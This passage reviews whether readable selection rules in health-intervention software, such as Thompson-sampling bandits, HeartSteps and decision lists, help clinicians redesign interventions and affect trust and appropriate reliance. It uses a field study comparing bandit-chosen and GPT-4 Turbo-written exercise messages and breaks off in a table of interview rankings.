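# Transparent intervention selection in clinical AI: whether clinicians can use it to improve interventions, and whether interpretability affects trust and adoption

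## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Some health software decides which part of an intervention a person receives, and some of it also keeps a record of those decisions that people can read. For example, a phone programme that encourages exercise sends a patient one of four kinds of message each day. The message may describe how a walk would help their heart and mood, warn them about the harm in skipping it, mention that others in the group are meeting their goals, or ask them to note how many minutes they have walked. The patient's clinician wants to know when each kind works. Perhaps warnings backfire on stressful days, or comparison with others only helps people who already feel confident. A readable record of the programme's choices might show this, and the clinician could then change the programme.

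Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, tried out a programme of this kind for four weeks with 54 people, mostly young adults at a university rather than patients. They did not test what clinicians could do with its records, leaving that to future work. Discussing the question requires defined terms, because "transparency" and "trust" each cover several things that can change separately.

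### How a programme chooses

The four kinds of message are behaviour change techniques, which are named, repeatable components of a behavioural intervention. A taxonomy by Michie and colleagues lists 93 techniques. Hofer and colleagues used only four (self-monitoring, gain-framing, loss-framing and social comparison) because each additional one would have substantially increased the data their learning algorithm needed.

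A just-in-time adaptive intervention repeatedly chooses among components according to the person's current state. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty, 2022) divides such interventions into six parts. The table lists these parts for the exercise programme and for a smoking programme, the worked example in *Missing data in microrandomized trials*.

| Part | Exercise messages | Smoking cessation |
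|---|---|---|
| Decision point: when the programme chooses | Once a day, at a time the person picks | Every two hours while the person is awake |
| Intervention options: what it can choose | Four kinds of message | A prompt for a low-effort coping strategy, a prompt for a more effortful one, or no prompt |
| Tailoring variables: what it knows about the person | Confidence about exercising, focus on gains or on losses, tendency to compare oneself with others | Self-reported stress |
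| Selection rule: how it gets from the variables to an option | An algorithm that learns from earlier ratings | If-then statements |
| Proximal outcome: the short-term target | A rating of the message's helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | Use of coping strategies in the past hour |
| Distal outcome: the long-term goal | Motivation to exercise | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 |

At decision point *t*, the selection rule *d*ₜ takes the tailoring variables *X*ₜ and returns an option, *A*ₜ = *d*ₜ(*X*ₜ). The programme then observes the proximal outcome *Y*ₜ₊₁. Neither step includes the distal outcome. Deliu and colleagues point out that just-in-time programmes optimise the proximal outcome and rely on domain knowledge to link it to the distal one. In the exercise programme, the algorithm learned only from the helpfulness rating. A clinician who read its record would learn which messages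 people thought helpful in which states of mind, but not whether those messages got anyone walking.

People can write a selection rule by hand. In a weight-loss example from Deliu and colleagues, patients with a body mass index above 30 get an app plus coaching, and the rest get the app alone. After two weeks, anyone losing half a pound a week or less also gets text messages. The type 2 diabetes programme studied in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* also used if-then rules. Its designers coded every message by technique, goal and time of day, and the software picked at random from the messages that fitted. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 just-in-time interventions for people aged 10 to 25 and found that the rules typically compared a symptom with a threshold. Readable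 rules are therefore common, but a rule that used to fit may stop fitting because, as *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) notes, a person's routines and responses to reminders change.

A learned rule is one that revises itself, such as the contextual bandit that Hofer and colleagues used. This algorithm picks an option based on the current context, observes a reward and updates its estimates. A clinician would mostly read its selection pattern, the record of the components it chose in each context and their estimated effects. A large language model can also choose the components, but it is an opaque model, meaning that nobody can read its workings directly.

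Clinical decision support is a related category, and most research on clinicians' trust in AI belongs to it. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, a page on a US government site, defines it as health information technology that helps care teams make better decisions, for instance through alerts, reminders or guidelines. Its users are professionals, whereas the exercise programme chooses a message and sends it to the patient without going through a clinician. US regulation also distinguishes between software for professionals and software for patients. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, software that advises professionals can fall outside device regulation if it meets four criteria. Software that advises patients or caregivers counts as a device, although the agency chooses not to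 enforce the device requirements for some functions.

The clinician's job also differs. A clinician using decision support accepts or rejects advice about one patient, whereas a clinician reviewing a selection pattern looks back over hundreds of choices the software has already made and decides whether to change the programme. Experiments on trust usually test whether clinicians accept or reject advice, so their results apply to redesigning a programme only by analogy.

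### Three things that go by the name of transparency

A readable selection rule shows how the programme chooses in general. If the rule sends warnings about inactivity to people with little confidence in their ability to exercise, a clinician can see that, think it a bad idea, and ask for a change that will affect every such patient. Hofer and colleagues claim this kind of transparency for their bandit, which links features of the person's context to choices in a way people can interpret.

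A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output produced after the output itself, such as a list of influential features or a heat map over a scan. The exercise study also contains one. In one version of the programme, a language model picked the technique, and the researchers instructed it to justify the pick in a field named "decision_process", which comes after the chosen technique in the output format. A clinician could use that text to judge whether a particular message was sensible. It is a much weaker basis for redesign because, as Hofer and colleagues write, nobody can fully trace why a language model selected a given technique. Even many plausible justifications do not provide a rule that someone could edit.

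Disclosure means telling people that AI was involved, or what kind of AI it was. Nine participants in the exercise study ranked ten messages, heard how each version of the programme worked, and ranked the same ten again. Their preferences shifted, so disclosure can evidently change opinions even though it gives no evidence about which technique suits which person.

Regulators use the idea in another way. One of the FDA's four criteria is that professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Whatever the software's complexity, the agency recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used, and by providing relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted inputs. A developer could plausibly do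 much of this with an opaque model and good documentation, so compliance would not show that the selection rule itself is readable.

### Trust, reliance, appropriate reliance and adoption

Trust is an attitude. Lee and See's widely used definition describes it as the belief that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. For a clinician, trust is a stated or felt willingness to depend on a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the clinician's decisions move toward the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Adoption is sustained use in routine care, by clinicians or by an institution.

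Reliance means following a system's recommendations, and appropriate reliance means following the correct ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are correct. One clinician follows those 80 and rejects the rest. Another follows 60 of the correct ones and all 20 of the wrong ones. Both have followed 80 recommendations, so they would score the same in a study that counted only agreement with the system.

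*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) uses a pair of measures that avoids this problem. In the study, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. Relative AI reliance is how often doctors switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The dermatologists switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept their answer in 487 of 569 (86%). Bad advice did them little harm, but they also gained very little from good advice, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

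Clinicians can trust a wrong AI recommendation less and still rely on it too much. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians fictional cases with AI recommendations, about half of them deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by roughly 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They accepted about 84% of the correct ones, so behaviour did follow trust to some extent. Still, a hospital that had only the trust ratings would have thought its staff safer than they were. The study was a small pilot, and its trust score included a question about how likely participants were to act on the advice, which if anything should have made trust and acceptance match more closely.

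Reliance can also rise without becoming more appropriate. Summing up earlier experiments, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely on AI more but did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have no choice but to rely on a system they do not trust. Their review found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices.

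Clinicians have adopted AI faster than they have come to trust it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 respondents used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026), about seven in ten of 519 clinicians used AI at work, and 89% of those users named lack of trust as a problem. By November, a further survey had found physicians' use rising sharply despite worries about accuracy (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026). These findings are self-reported, and most of the use in the American Medical Association's survey was for documentation and summaries. A doctor who lets AI draft a note would not necessarily let it choose a treatment. Adoption by an institution also does not guarantee use by its staff, who may dismiss the alerts from a system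 their hospital has installed.

### The three open questions, and who would act on the answers

Hofer and colleagues raise three questions for future research. The first is whether clinicians can refine an intervention's design better with transparent selection patterns than with an opaque system. The second is whether interpretability improves trust or adoption in clinical settings. The third is whether being able to inspect which techniques work in which contexts leads to meaningful improvements.

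This matters a good deal for hybrid systems, in which an interpretable part makes some of the decisions and an opaque part makes the rest. One version of the exercise programme was a hybrid in which the bandit chose the technique and a language model wrote the message. Participants found its messages no more helpful than those from the language model alone. If the interpretable part does not make the messages better for the people who receive them, much of the case for keeping it depends on what clinicians can do with it, an advantage that Hofer and colleagues call theoretical.

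Finding out whether a readable pattern helps clinicians refine interventions would require giving similar clinicians the same redesign task, some with a readable pattern and some with an opaque system, and comparing the redesigned interventions. Finding out whether the redesigns actually improve interventions would require following patients afterward. Clinicians might make better-reasoned changes with a readable pattern and still not improve patients' health, either because the pattern was noise or because helpfulness ratings were the wrong target.

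The question combines trust and adoption, which can change independently, and omits appropriate reliance, which arguably matters most for patients. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of acute-care staff, 45 of 57 reported that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, but this is a self-reported attitude. On behaviour, the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found two studies in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or closer integration into the workflow.

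"Clinicians" is also a loose term for the people who would refine the interventions. A treating clinician knows the patient and can override a choice or take the patient off the programme, but may not have access to the programme's rules. Clinical researchers can rewrite the messages, drop a technique or run another trial. Data scientists make decisions that a treating clinician may never see, such as which tailoring variables to use and how to configure the algorithm. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* lists these among the difficult design decisions and adds that each deployment is essential for improving the programme but can be costly. Deliu and colleagues attribute the limited real-life use of learning algorithms in this field partly to poor cooperation between the people who develop the methods and the people who apply them.

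The evidence divides along the same lines. Experiments on trust and reliance can recruit practising nurses and doctors, but these participants judge advice rather than redesign interventions. Redesign requires trial data and control over the software, which research teams have and wards and clinics usually lack. If a research team improves a programme after studying its selection patterns, that bears directly on whether inspection can lead to improvements. It is much weaker evidence that a cardiologist or physiotherapist viewing the same patterns between appointments would do as well.

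## How a transparent selection rule works and what it shows

The bandit in the exercise study can be written in a few lines of algebra, which determine much of what a clinician could learn from its record. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the equations in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, which covers the same four-week trial that Hofer and colleagues describe.

### Thompson sampling, step by step

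The algorithm is contextual Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible values for how well each technique works, rather than a single estimate. At each decision point *t*, it goes through five steps.

1. It observes the context *X*ₜ, which is three numbers from the person's daily questionnaire: confidence about exercising (1 to 100), openness to social influence (1 to 100), and focus on losses or gains (−3 to +3).
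2. It draws one set of coefficients at random from its current beliefs. The set has two parts: β, with one weight for each context number, and γ, with one value for each technique. The beliefs form a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve over several quantities at once. Its mean *m*ₜ holds the best estimates, and its covariance *S*ₜ holds the uncertainty about them.
3. It computes an expected rating for every technique *a*, using the formula *X*ₜ′β + *D*(*a*)′γ, and picks the technique with the highest result. The first term multiplies each context number by its weight and adds up the products. *D*(*a*) is a row of four digits, with a 1 for technique *a* and 0 for the rest, so the second term is just that technique's own value, γₐ.
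4. The app delivers the message, and the person rates it from 1 to 5. This rating is the reward *R*ₜ.
5. The algorithm adds the context, technique and rating to its history and recalculates *m*ₜ and *S*ₜ.

The random draw in step 2 makes the algorithm try techniques other than the one with the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate is 3.0 for gain-framing and 2.7 for social comparison, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. If these were the only two options, social comparison would have the higher draw about 24% of the time. If more ratings cut both standard deviations to 0.1 and the estimates stayed the same, that would fall to about 2%. The algorithm therefore tries a technique that looks second best fairly often early on and rarely later.

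In the exercise study, all participants shared one model, so its coefficients describe the group and not any one person. The researchers ran separate copies of the model for the template messages and the hybrid. Hofer and colleagues report that participants rated 191 messages from the template copy and 183 from the hybrid copy, which is not much data for comparing four techniques.

### Where the context drops out

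The formula in step 3 has a consequence that is easy to miss. The weights in β are the same for every technique, so the context adds the same amount to every technique's score. Subtract the score of technique *b* from that of technique *a*, and the context is gone:

(*X*ₜ′β + γₐ) − (*X*ₜ′β + γ_b) = γₐ − γ_b

The table shows this with invented numbers. It uses only one context number, confidence, with a drawn weight of 0.01 per point.

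| Technique | Drawn value γ | Score at confidence 20 | Score at confidence 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Gain-framing | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Loss-framing | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Social comparison | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The confident person is expected to rate every technique higher, but gain-framing's expected rating is 0.4 higher in both columns. No value of the context can change the order of the techniques. The published rule can therefore learn which technique people rate best on average, but not which is best in a given context. Including the context still helps a little, because it accounts for some of the variation in ratings and so makes the estimates of γ more precise.

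To show which technique works best in which context, the rule would need interaction terms, which let a context number have a different weight for each technique. Suppose confidence added a further 0.01 per point for social comparison only. Social comparison would then score 2.9 at confidence 20, below gain-framing, but 4.1 at confidence 80, the highest of the four techniques. With four techniques and three context numbers, a rule with all the interaction terms has 16 coefficients instead of 7.

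Hofer and colleagues claim that the bandit provides a readable link from context to choice, which would require interaction terms. The deployed software may therefore have had these terms even though the paper's equations lack them. Song and colleagues did include nine interactions in the statistical model they fitted after the trial, but none was statistically significant, so a rule with interactions might not have found a clear pattern in four weeks either.

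Someone reading the record without the equations could easily misinterpret it. The bandit's choices shift over the weeks as it learns. If it came to send fewer warnings just as exams were making participants less confident, a tally would show fewer warnings on low-confidence days, and a clinician might conclude that the bandit had learned to spare people who were struggling. The published rule could not have learned that, nor could it have learned that warnings backfire on stressful days, since the app collected answers about stress and mood but the bandit did not use them. Anyone can discover these limits by reading the rule, which isn't possible when a language model picks the technique.

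How much the missing terms matter depends on whether context changes the notification's effect. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, simulated both cases for LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. Their simple algorithm had the same structure as Song's formula, with terms for the notification and the context but no interactions between them. When context did not change the notification's effect, the simple algorithm did best because it had the least to learn. When context mattered a lot, it did much worse than the two algorithms that included interactions, by a much larger margin than its lead in the first case. The researchers built the second simulation so that context mattered, in line with what they expected of such trials.

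### A rule in which the state changes the choice

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to move more. Five times a day, it decides whether to send an activity suggestion suited to the person's surroundings. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed its selection rule, and Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, describe the version used in a trial with 91 people. The model of the reward is

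*R*ₜ = *g*(*S*ₜ)′α + *A*ₜ *f*(*S*ₜ)′β + εₜ

Here *R*ₜ is the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes, *S*ₜ is the person's current state, and *A*ₜ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it does not. The features in *g* predict how much the person will walk anyway, and those in *f* may change how well a suggestion works. α and β are the coefficients for these two sets of features, and εₜ is noise. (β is a different quantity from the β in the exercise study.)

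Comparing "send" with "don't send" cancels the *g* term, just as it cancelled the context before, and leaves *f*(*S*ₜ)′β, the advantage of sending a suggestion, which varies with the state. The HeartSteps team sorted features into the two groups partly by analysing an earlier study of 37 adults. The number of steps in the previous half hour strongly predicted the number in the next, but did not significantly predict the effect of a suggestion, so it went into *g* only. Besides a constant, *f* has four features: how many suggestions the person has had recently (the "dosage"), whether they have been using the app much, whether they are at home or work, or elsewhere, and whether their activity at that time of day has been unusually variable over the past week.

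The algorithm runs separately for each person and updates its beliefs about β every night. It then computes the probability that the advantage exceeds a threshold:

P = Φ( (μ′*f*(*s*) − η(*x*)) / √(*f*(*s*)′Σ*f*(*s*)) )

μ and Σ are the current mean and covariance of β, so the top line is the expected advantage in state *s* minus the threshold, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that advantage. Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. The threshold η(*x*) stands for the future cost of sending another suggestion to someone whose dosage is already *x*. Liao and colleagues included it because suggestions in the earlier study seemed to work less well after a run of them.

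If the advantage has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is zero, the ratio is 1.5 and P is about 0.93. The app sends the suggestion with probability 0.8, however, because the rule keeps the probability between 0.2 and 0.8. These limits keep the algorithm testing both options and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, which make later analyses of the data unstable.

Ghosh and colleagues' version also rescales P between the limits. The sending probability is 0.2 when P is 0.5 or less, then rises linearly to 0.8 when P is 0.875. The table applies this rule to four invented cases.

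| Mean advantage | Standard deviation | Threshold | P | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The second and third cases end at the same sending probability, one because the person has had a lot of suggestions lately and the other because the algorithm has little evidence about this state. A clinician who saw only "51%" couldn't tell the two cases apart, and might well conclude that suggestions are useless to this patient about half the time, which is wrong in both cases.

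### What a clinician could be shown

**Coefficients** show most directly what works when. A negative coefficient for being away from home and work would mean suggestions do less good there. It would not mean that moving the patient home would help, because the trial randomised suggestions, not locations. The units also need translating. An advantage of 0.3 in natural logarithms is roughly a 35% increase in steps over half an hour, which may be very few steps for someone sitting at a desk.

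It also matters which coefficients the clinician sees. Only those that multiply the choice itself, like β in HeartSteps, can give a reason to prefer one technique over another. In the exercise study, people in a better mood rated messages slightly higher, which describes how people rate messages but doesn't help a clinician choose between techniques.

These estimates can still mislead if the rest of the model is wrong. Liao and colleagues reduced this risk with action-centring, which replaces *A*ₜ with *A*ₜ minus the probability of sending a suggestion when the algorithm learns. The estimated effect of a suggestion then stays unbiased even if the model badly misjudges how much people would walk anyway, provided that the model of the effect is right. If that is wrong too, the estimates are still a usable linear approximation, whereas without centring they might not converge to anything useful.

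Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, went further and designed a selection rule to be readable. One part of their algorithm, which can be fairly complicated, estimates rewards. A second, simpler part decides whether to send an intervention, with probability e^(*g*(*s*)′θ) / (1 + e^(*g*(*s*)′θ)) of sending, so the sign of each coefficient in θ shows whether a variable makes sending more or less likely. They suggest that if the confidence interval for a location variable's coefficient includes zero, designers might stop tracking GPS, which drains the battery. Designers could likewise stop asking about mood if the interval for mood includes zero. But an interval that includes zero may also just mean that the study was too small. The size of θ is harder to interpret, because the algorithm deliberately holds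 it down to keep the choices varied.

Every coefficient should be reported with its uncertainty, which Thompson sampling already uses to choose interventions. This uncertainty doesn't account for errors in the model itself. If stress matters and the model leaves it out, more data will narrow the intervals without correcting the model. Ghosh and colleagues plot the advantage divided by its standard deviation for individual users over time. For one user, the line was mostly above zero when recent activity had been steady and mostly below zero when it had been variable. Chance can produce such a pattern, so it may not reflect a real trait of that user. A high value can also come from a tiny effect estimated very precisely, because the plotted figure combines size and certainty.

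**Selection probabilities** are probably the easiest to read, at least when contexts are few. All the context variables in LowSalt4Life 2 are categories, such as weekend or weekday, so Gonzalez and colleagues could list every combination in a table with its probability of sending a notification. A clinician could look up the probability for "weekday evening, cold, has not opened the app this week". Some combinations have no data of their own, however. If the trial began in summer and nobody had yet visited a restaurant in cold weather, the team filled the row with an average or used the value for "cool". Readers can't tell these rows from the others unless the table marks them.

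**Logs** record what the software did and are needed to check that it followed the rule. Gonzalez and colleagues grouped decisions by the intended probability of sending a notification, then compared that probability with how often notifications were sent. In three groups the difference was statistically significant, though the team judged it acceptable. Separate checks found a data-collection fault caused by software updates, which the team fixed within days. Logs can also be wrong. During the HeartSteps trial, sensor data sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm used filled-in values, and the team later updated the database with the real ones. Someone who recalculated those decisions from the database might get different answers from the algorithm's and would have no way of knowing why.

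### Decision lists and policy trees

The rules so far are weighted sums. A decision list looks more like a clinical guideline. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, estimated one from trial data on chronic depression:

- If the somatic anxiety score is above 1 and the retardation score (slowed movement and thought) is above 2, give the antidepressant nefazodone.
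- Otherwise, if the Hamilton anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
- Otherwise, give both.

Each condition may involve at most two variables. Zhang and colleagues prefer thresholds like these to weighted sums because clinicians see them more often in practice. By that standard, the HeartSteps rule is fairly hard to read. Lists can also save effort, because a patient who meets the first condition never needs the Hamilton or sleep scores.

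The method looks for a good list by estimating each candidate's value, meaning the average outcome if every patient received the treatment that list assigns. Trying all possible lists would take too long, so the method finds the best list with one condition, keeps that condition or its opposite, then searches for the best second condition, and continues in the same way. The estimate of a given list's value is reliable in large samples if either the model of who got which treatment or the model of outcomes is correct. In a randomised trial, the treatment model is known by design. With ordinary patient records, the method also has to assume that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which nobody can test.

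Lakkaraju (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Regimes for Treatment Recommendation*, learned lists from records of this kind for asthma patients. The method also weighs costs, which *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes* (2016) divides into the cost of treatment and the cost of assessing the patient. A list may therefore put a question first because it is cheap to answer, rather than for a medical reason.

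Lists are easy to read, but readers can infer too much from them. The second line of the depression list applies only to patients whom the first line has not already assigned to nefazodone, so it does not show that psychotherapy is best for all anxious patients who sleep badly. Two different lists can also assign every patient the same treatment. For example, "Over 60, treatment A; otherwise, if blood pressure is high, B; otherwise C" is equivalent to "60 or under with high blood pressure, B; otherwise, if over 60, A; otherwise C". A clinician who assumes the first line is the most important finding would draw different conclusions from the two lists.

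A policy tree, like a list, uses a series of yes-or-no questions to choose a treatment. In a list, one answer to each question always leads directly to a treatment, but in a tree both answers can lead to further questions. A tree can therefore use different questions for different patients, but it grows quickly. With two questions per patient it can have up to four endpoints, and with five it can have up to 32.

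Unlike a bandit's coefficients, lists and trees don't show how much better the chosen treatment is. A Hamilton score of 24 instead of 23 can switch a patient from combined treatment to psychotherapy alone, even if the expected outcomes are almost identical. A clinician deciding whether to overrule the list would want to know how small the difference is. However, a published list stays the same long enough for people to debate it, while HeartSteps may have slightly different coefficients for every user every morning. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of debate as part of a cycle in which a rule is derived from data, clinicians examine whether it makes scientific sense, and the rule is tested on new data.

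### Why more options make a rule harder to read

HeartSteps chooses between sending and not sending, so one advantage per state is enough to describe its choice. Four techniques need three comparisons with a reference technique, and the full taxonomy of 93 would need 92. With three context numbers and interactions, the 16 coefficients for four techniques would become 372. Each would also rest on less data, since every message tests only one technique, so a clinician would face a much longer list of much less precise estimates.

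More context has a similar effect. Gonzalez and colleagues compare two models for five yes-or-no context variables. The simple one has 6 coefficients. The other adds interactions between pairs of variables, and between the notification and both single variables and pairs. They report 50 coefficients for it, though counting each pair once gives 31. Their largest model took more than 14 days to run in each simulation. In the trial, they let the number of interactions depend on how much the data varied, up to a limit. This is sensible, but a missing interaction may then reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of effect.

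Hofer and colleagues mention that neural bandits could handle many more techniques, but warn that they may be less interpretable. A neural bandit replaces the weighted sum with a network of layered calculations in which each weight affects many techniques and contexts, so no single number represents the effect of loss-framing on people with low confidence. Researchers could still tabulate the network's choices for different contexts, but the table would cover only the contexts they tried.

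They also suggest a hierarchical bandit, which would first choose a category of techniques and then a technique within it. A clinician could then at least interpret the choice among the few categories, even where there was too little data to conclude much about the choice of technique.

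## A field study that separated choosing a technique from writing the message

Limiting the bandit to four techniques kept the exercise programme's rule short, but each technique had only one fixed text, so people soon saw the same messages again. To avoid this repetition, Hofer and colleagues used a language model to write the messages. They expected the combination to work best, with the bandit choosing techniques systematically and the language model fitting each message to the person's day. They compared it with versions that used only the bandit or only the language model.

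### Five ways to produce a message

The researchers recruited people through university departments and campus flyers. Of the 93 who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment, 28 completed the final questionnaire and 9 gave interviews. Their average age was about 22.

Each day for 28 days, participants answered the daily questions and wrote a few lines about what was affecting them. The app then picked one of five approaches, each with a 20% chance, and did not reveal which. Because everyone received a mix of approaches, the researchers could compare the same person's ratings of each. The 54 participants rated 941 messages.

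| Approach | Who or what picks the technique | Who or what writes the message | Ratings | Mean helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Psychologists, in advance | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Psychologists, in advance | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model alone | Language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | Language model | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
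| Hybrid | Bandit | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, always received the person's three context numbers and written reflection. When it worked alone, its prompt also contained descriptions of the four techniques, the template for each as an example, and an instruction to choose the most appropriate technique.

In the hybrid, the software gave the language model the technique the bandit chose. The prompt included a "hard constraint" to personalise strictly within that technique and not to switch. The language model also had to repeat the technique's name exactly in its output. Only the bandit learned from the person's rating.

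It is less clear what the version with history received. Song and colleagues describe the history as the last ten interactions, including the techniques used and the person's ratings. But the prompt they print includes at most five earlier messages, described as sent to "different users", and no ratings. The language model may therefore have received its earlier messages without any information about whether the person liked them.

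### Better wording, but no sign of better choices

Participants rated messages from the language model about a point higher than templates. In a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for some people rating everything higher than others do, random templates scored 0.93 points lower than the language model alone, and bandit-chosen templates scored 1.03 points lower (both p < .001).

The bandit's choices made no detectable difference. The cleanest test compares the two template versions, which used the same four texts and differed only in whether the bandit or random choice selected among them. The bandit's mean was 0.14 higher, about one standard error of the difference, but in the regression it was slightly lower than random choice. When the language model wrote the messages, the hybrid and the language model alone had the same mean, 3.79. In the regression, the hybrid was 0.20 points higher,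 which isn't statistically significant (p = .117).

The 0.20 estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for technique, so it compares hybrid messages with the language model's own messages of the same kind. This adjustment largely removes the bandit's only contribution, which was choosing a different technique. The equal raw means are a better guide to which system people found more helpful overall. The results don't prove that the two are equally good, though. The 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so the hybrid could be almost half a point better on this adjusted comparison. The interval may also be too narrow. Hofer and colleagues describe a regression in which the differences between approaches can vary from person to person, but Song and colleagues attribute the same coefficients to a simpler one without that feature.

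It is also hard to tell what people liked about the language model's messages. The gain-framing template is always the same 23 words, while one of the hybrid's gain-framed messages has 58 words and congratulates the person on lifting weights and walking for an hour that day. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length alone may have raised ratings. Hofer and colleagues put more weight on whether a message acknowledged what the person had written. One interviewee complained of writing a whole paragraph and getting a reply about recording minutes walked. Others felt ignored when they shared something serious and got a generic reply. This explanation is plausible, but the templates were also shorter and more repetitive, so the study cannot separate these causes. People might also have minded the templates less if the app had not asked them to write anything.

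The preference for a language model's writing seems to extend beyond these templates. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 632 people compared messages by human experts with messages from a language model trained on a theory of behaviour change. When the messages matched the person's readiness to change, 68% preferred the language model's.

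Neither result shows that anyone exercised more. In the exercise study, 28 people completed a motivation questionnaire both before and after. Afterward, they reported less guilt about not exercising but agreed more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was significant after correction for the 24 questions, and the second questionnaire fell in the exam period. The questionnaire also could not have identified the best approach, because everyone had received all five. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found positive effects on engagement but only limited evidence of a lasting effect on measured activity.

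### Why the language models kept choosing gain-framing

The language model chose gain-framing for 60–70% of messages when it selected the technique, with or without history. Hofer and colleagues report that the bandits spread their choices more evenly, and they consider this an advantage of the hybrid.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often the bandits chose gain-framing. Of the 936 messages with a recorded technique, 404 used it. If the random templates used it a quarter of the time and the language models 60–70% of the time, the two bandit versions used it for about 24–34% of their messages, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The bandits were therefore still choosing almost at random, or favoured gain-framing only mildly, which would explain why they did no better than random templates.

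This makes the even spread less impressive, since Thompson sampling explores less as it learns. Participants rated gain-framing highest, at 3.74 on average, and loss-framing lowest, at 2.93. With more data, the bandits would presumably have concentrated on gain-framing too. Part of gain-framing's lead arose because the language models used it so often and people liked their writing. Adjusting for this and other factors shrank its lead over self-monitoring from 0.52 to 0.23 points, but the difference remained significant. Gain-framing may simply have been a good default, since earlier research that Hofer and colleagues cite also found that it promotes physical activity fairly consistently, while results for loss-framing are mixed.

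The version without history could not have based its preference on the ratings, and the version with history may not have either. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the version without history relied on associations from its training, and that the history reinforced early choices. The wording of the prompt could be a simpler explanation. On the scale for focus on losses or gains, the prompt labels a positive score "gain framing" and a negative score "loss framing". If most participants scored above zero, a language model that followed these labels would choose gain framing on most days. Deleting the labels and rerunning the prompt on the same inputs would test this without new participants.

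Language models sometimes spread their choices across several techniques. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*, Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025) tested HealthGuru, a sleep chatbot in which a language model chose from seven groups of techniques. The most common, providing knowledge, accounted for 23.8% of interactions. People asked this chatbot questions, which probably called for more varied replies than a daily prompt to exercise.

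Even if gain-framing is the best technique on average, the language models' concentration on it makes the programme harder to redesign, because it leaves little data on the other three techniques. Of the 386 messages for which language models chose the technique, only about 115 to 155 used one of those three. The models' choices also depended on what people had written. If they sent warnings mostly to people who sounded cheerful, high ratings for warnings might only reflect the cheerfulness. An analyst can calculate the bandit's choice probabilities from its rule and data, and use them to correct for its tendency to favour some techniques. For a language model, the analyst would have to estimate these probabilities by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers.

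### What changed when people learned how the messages were made

Each interviewee twice ranked ten messages, the latest two they had received from each approach. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is the most preferred, before and after the researchers explained the techniques and approaches.

| Approach | Before the explanation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with history | 2.74 | 2.57 |
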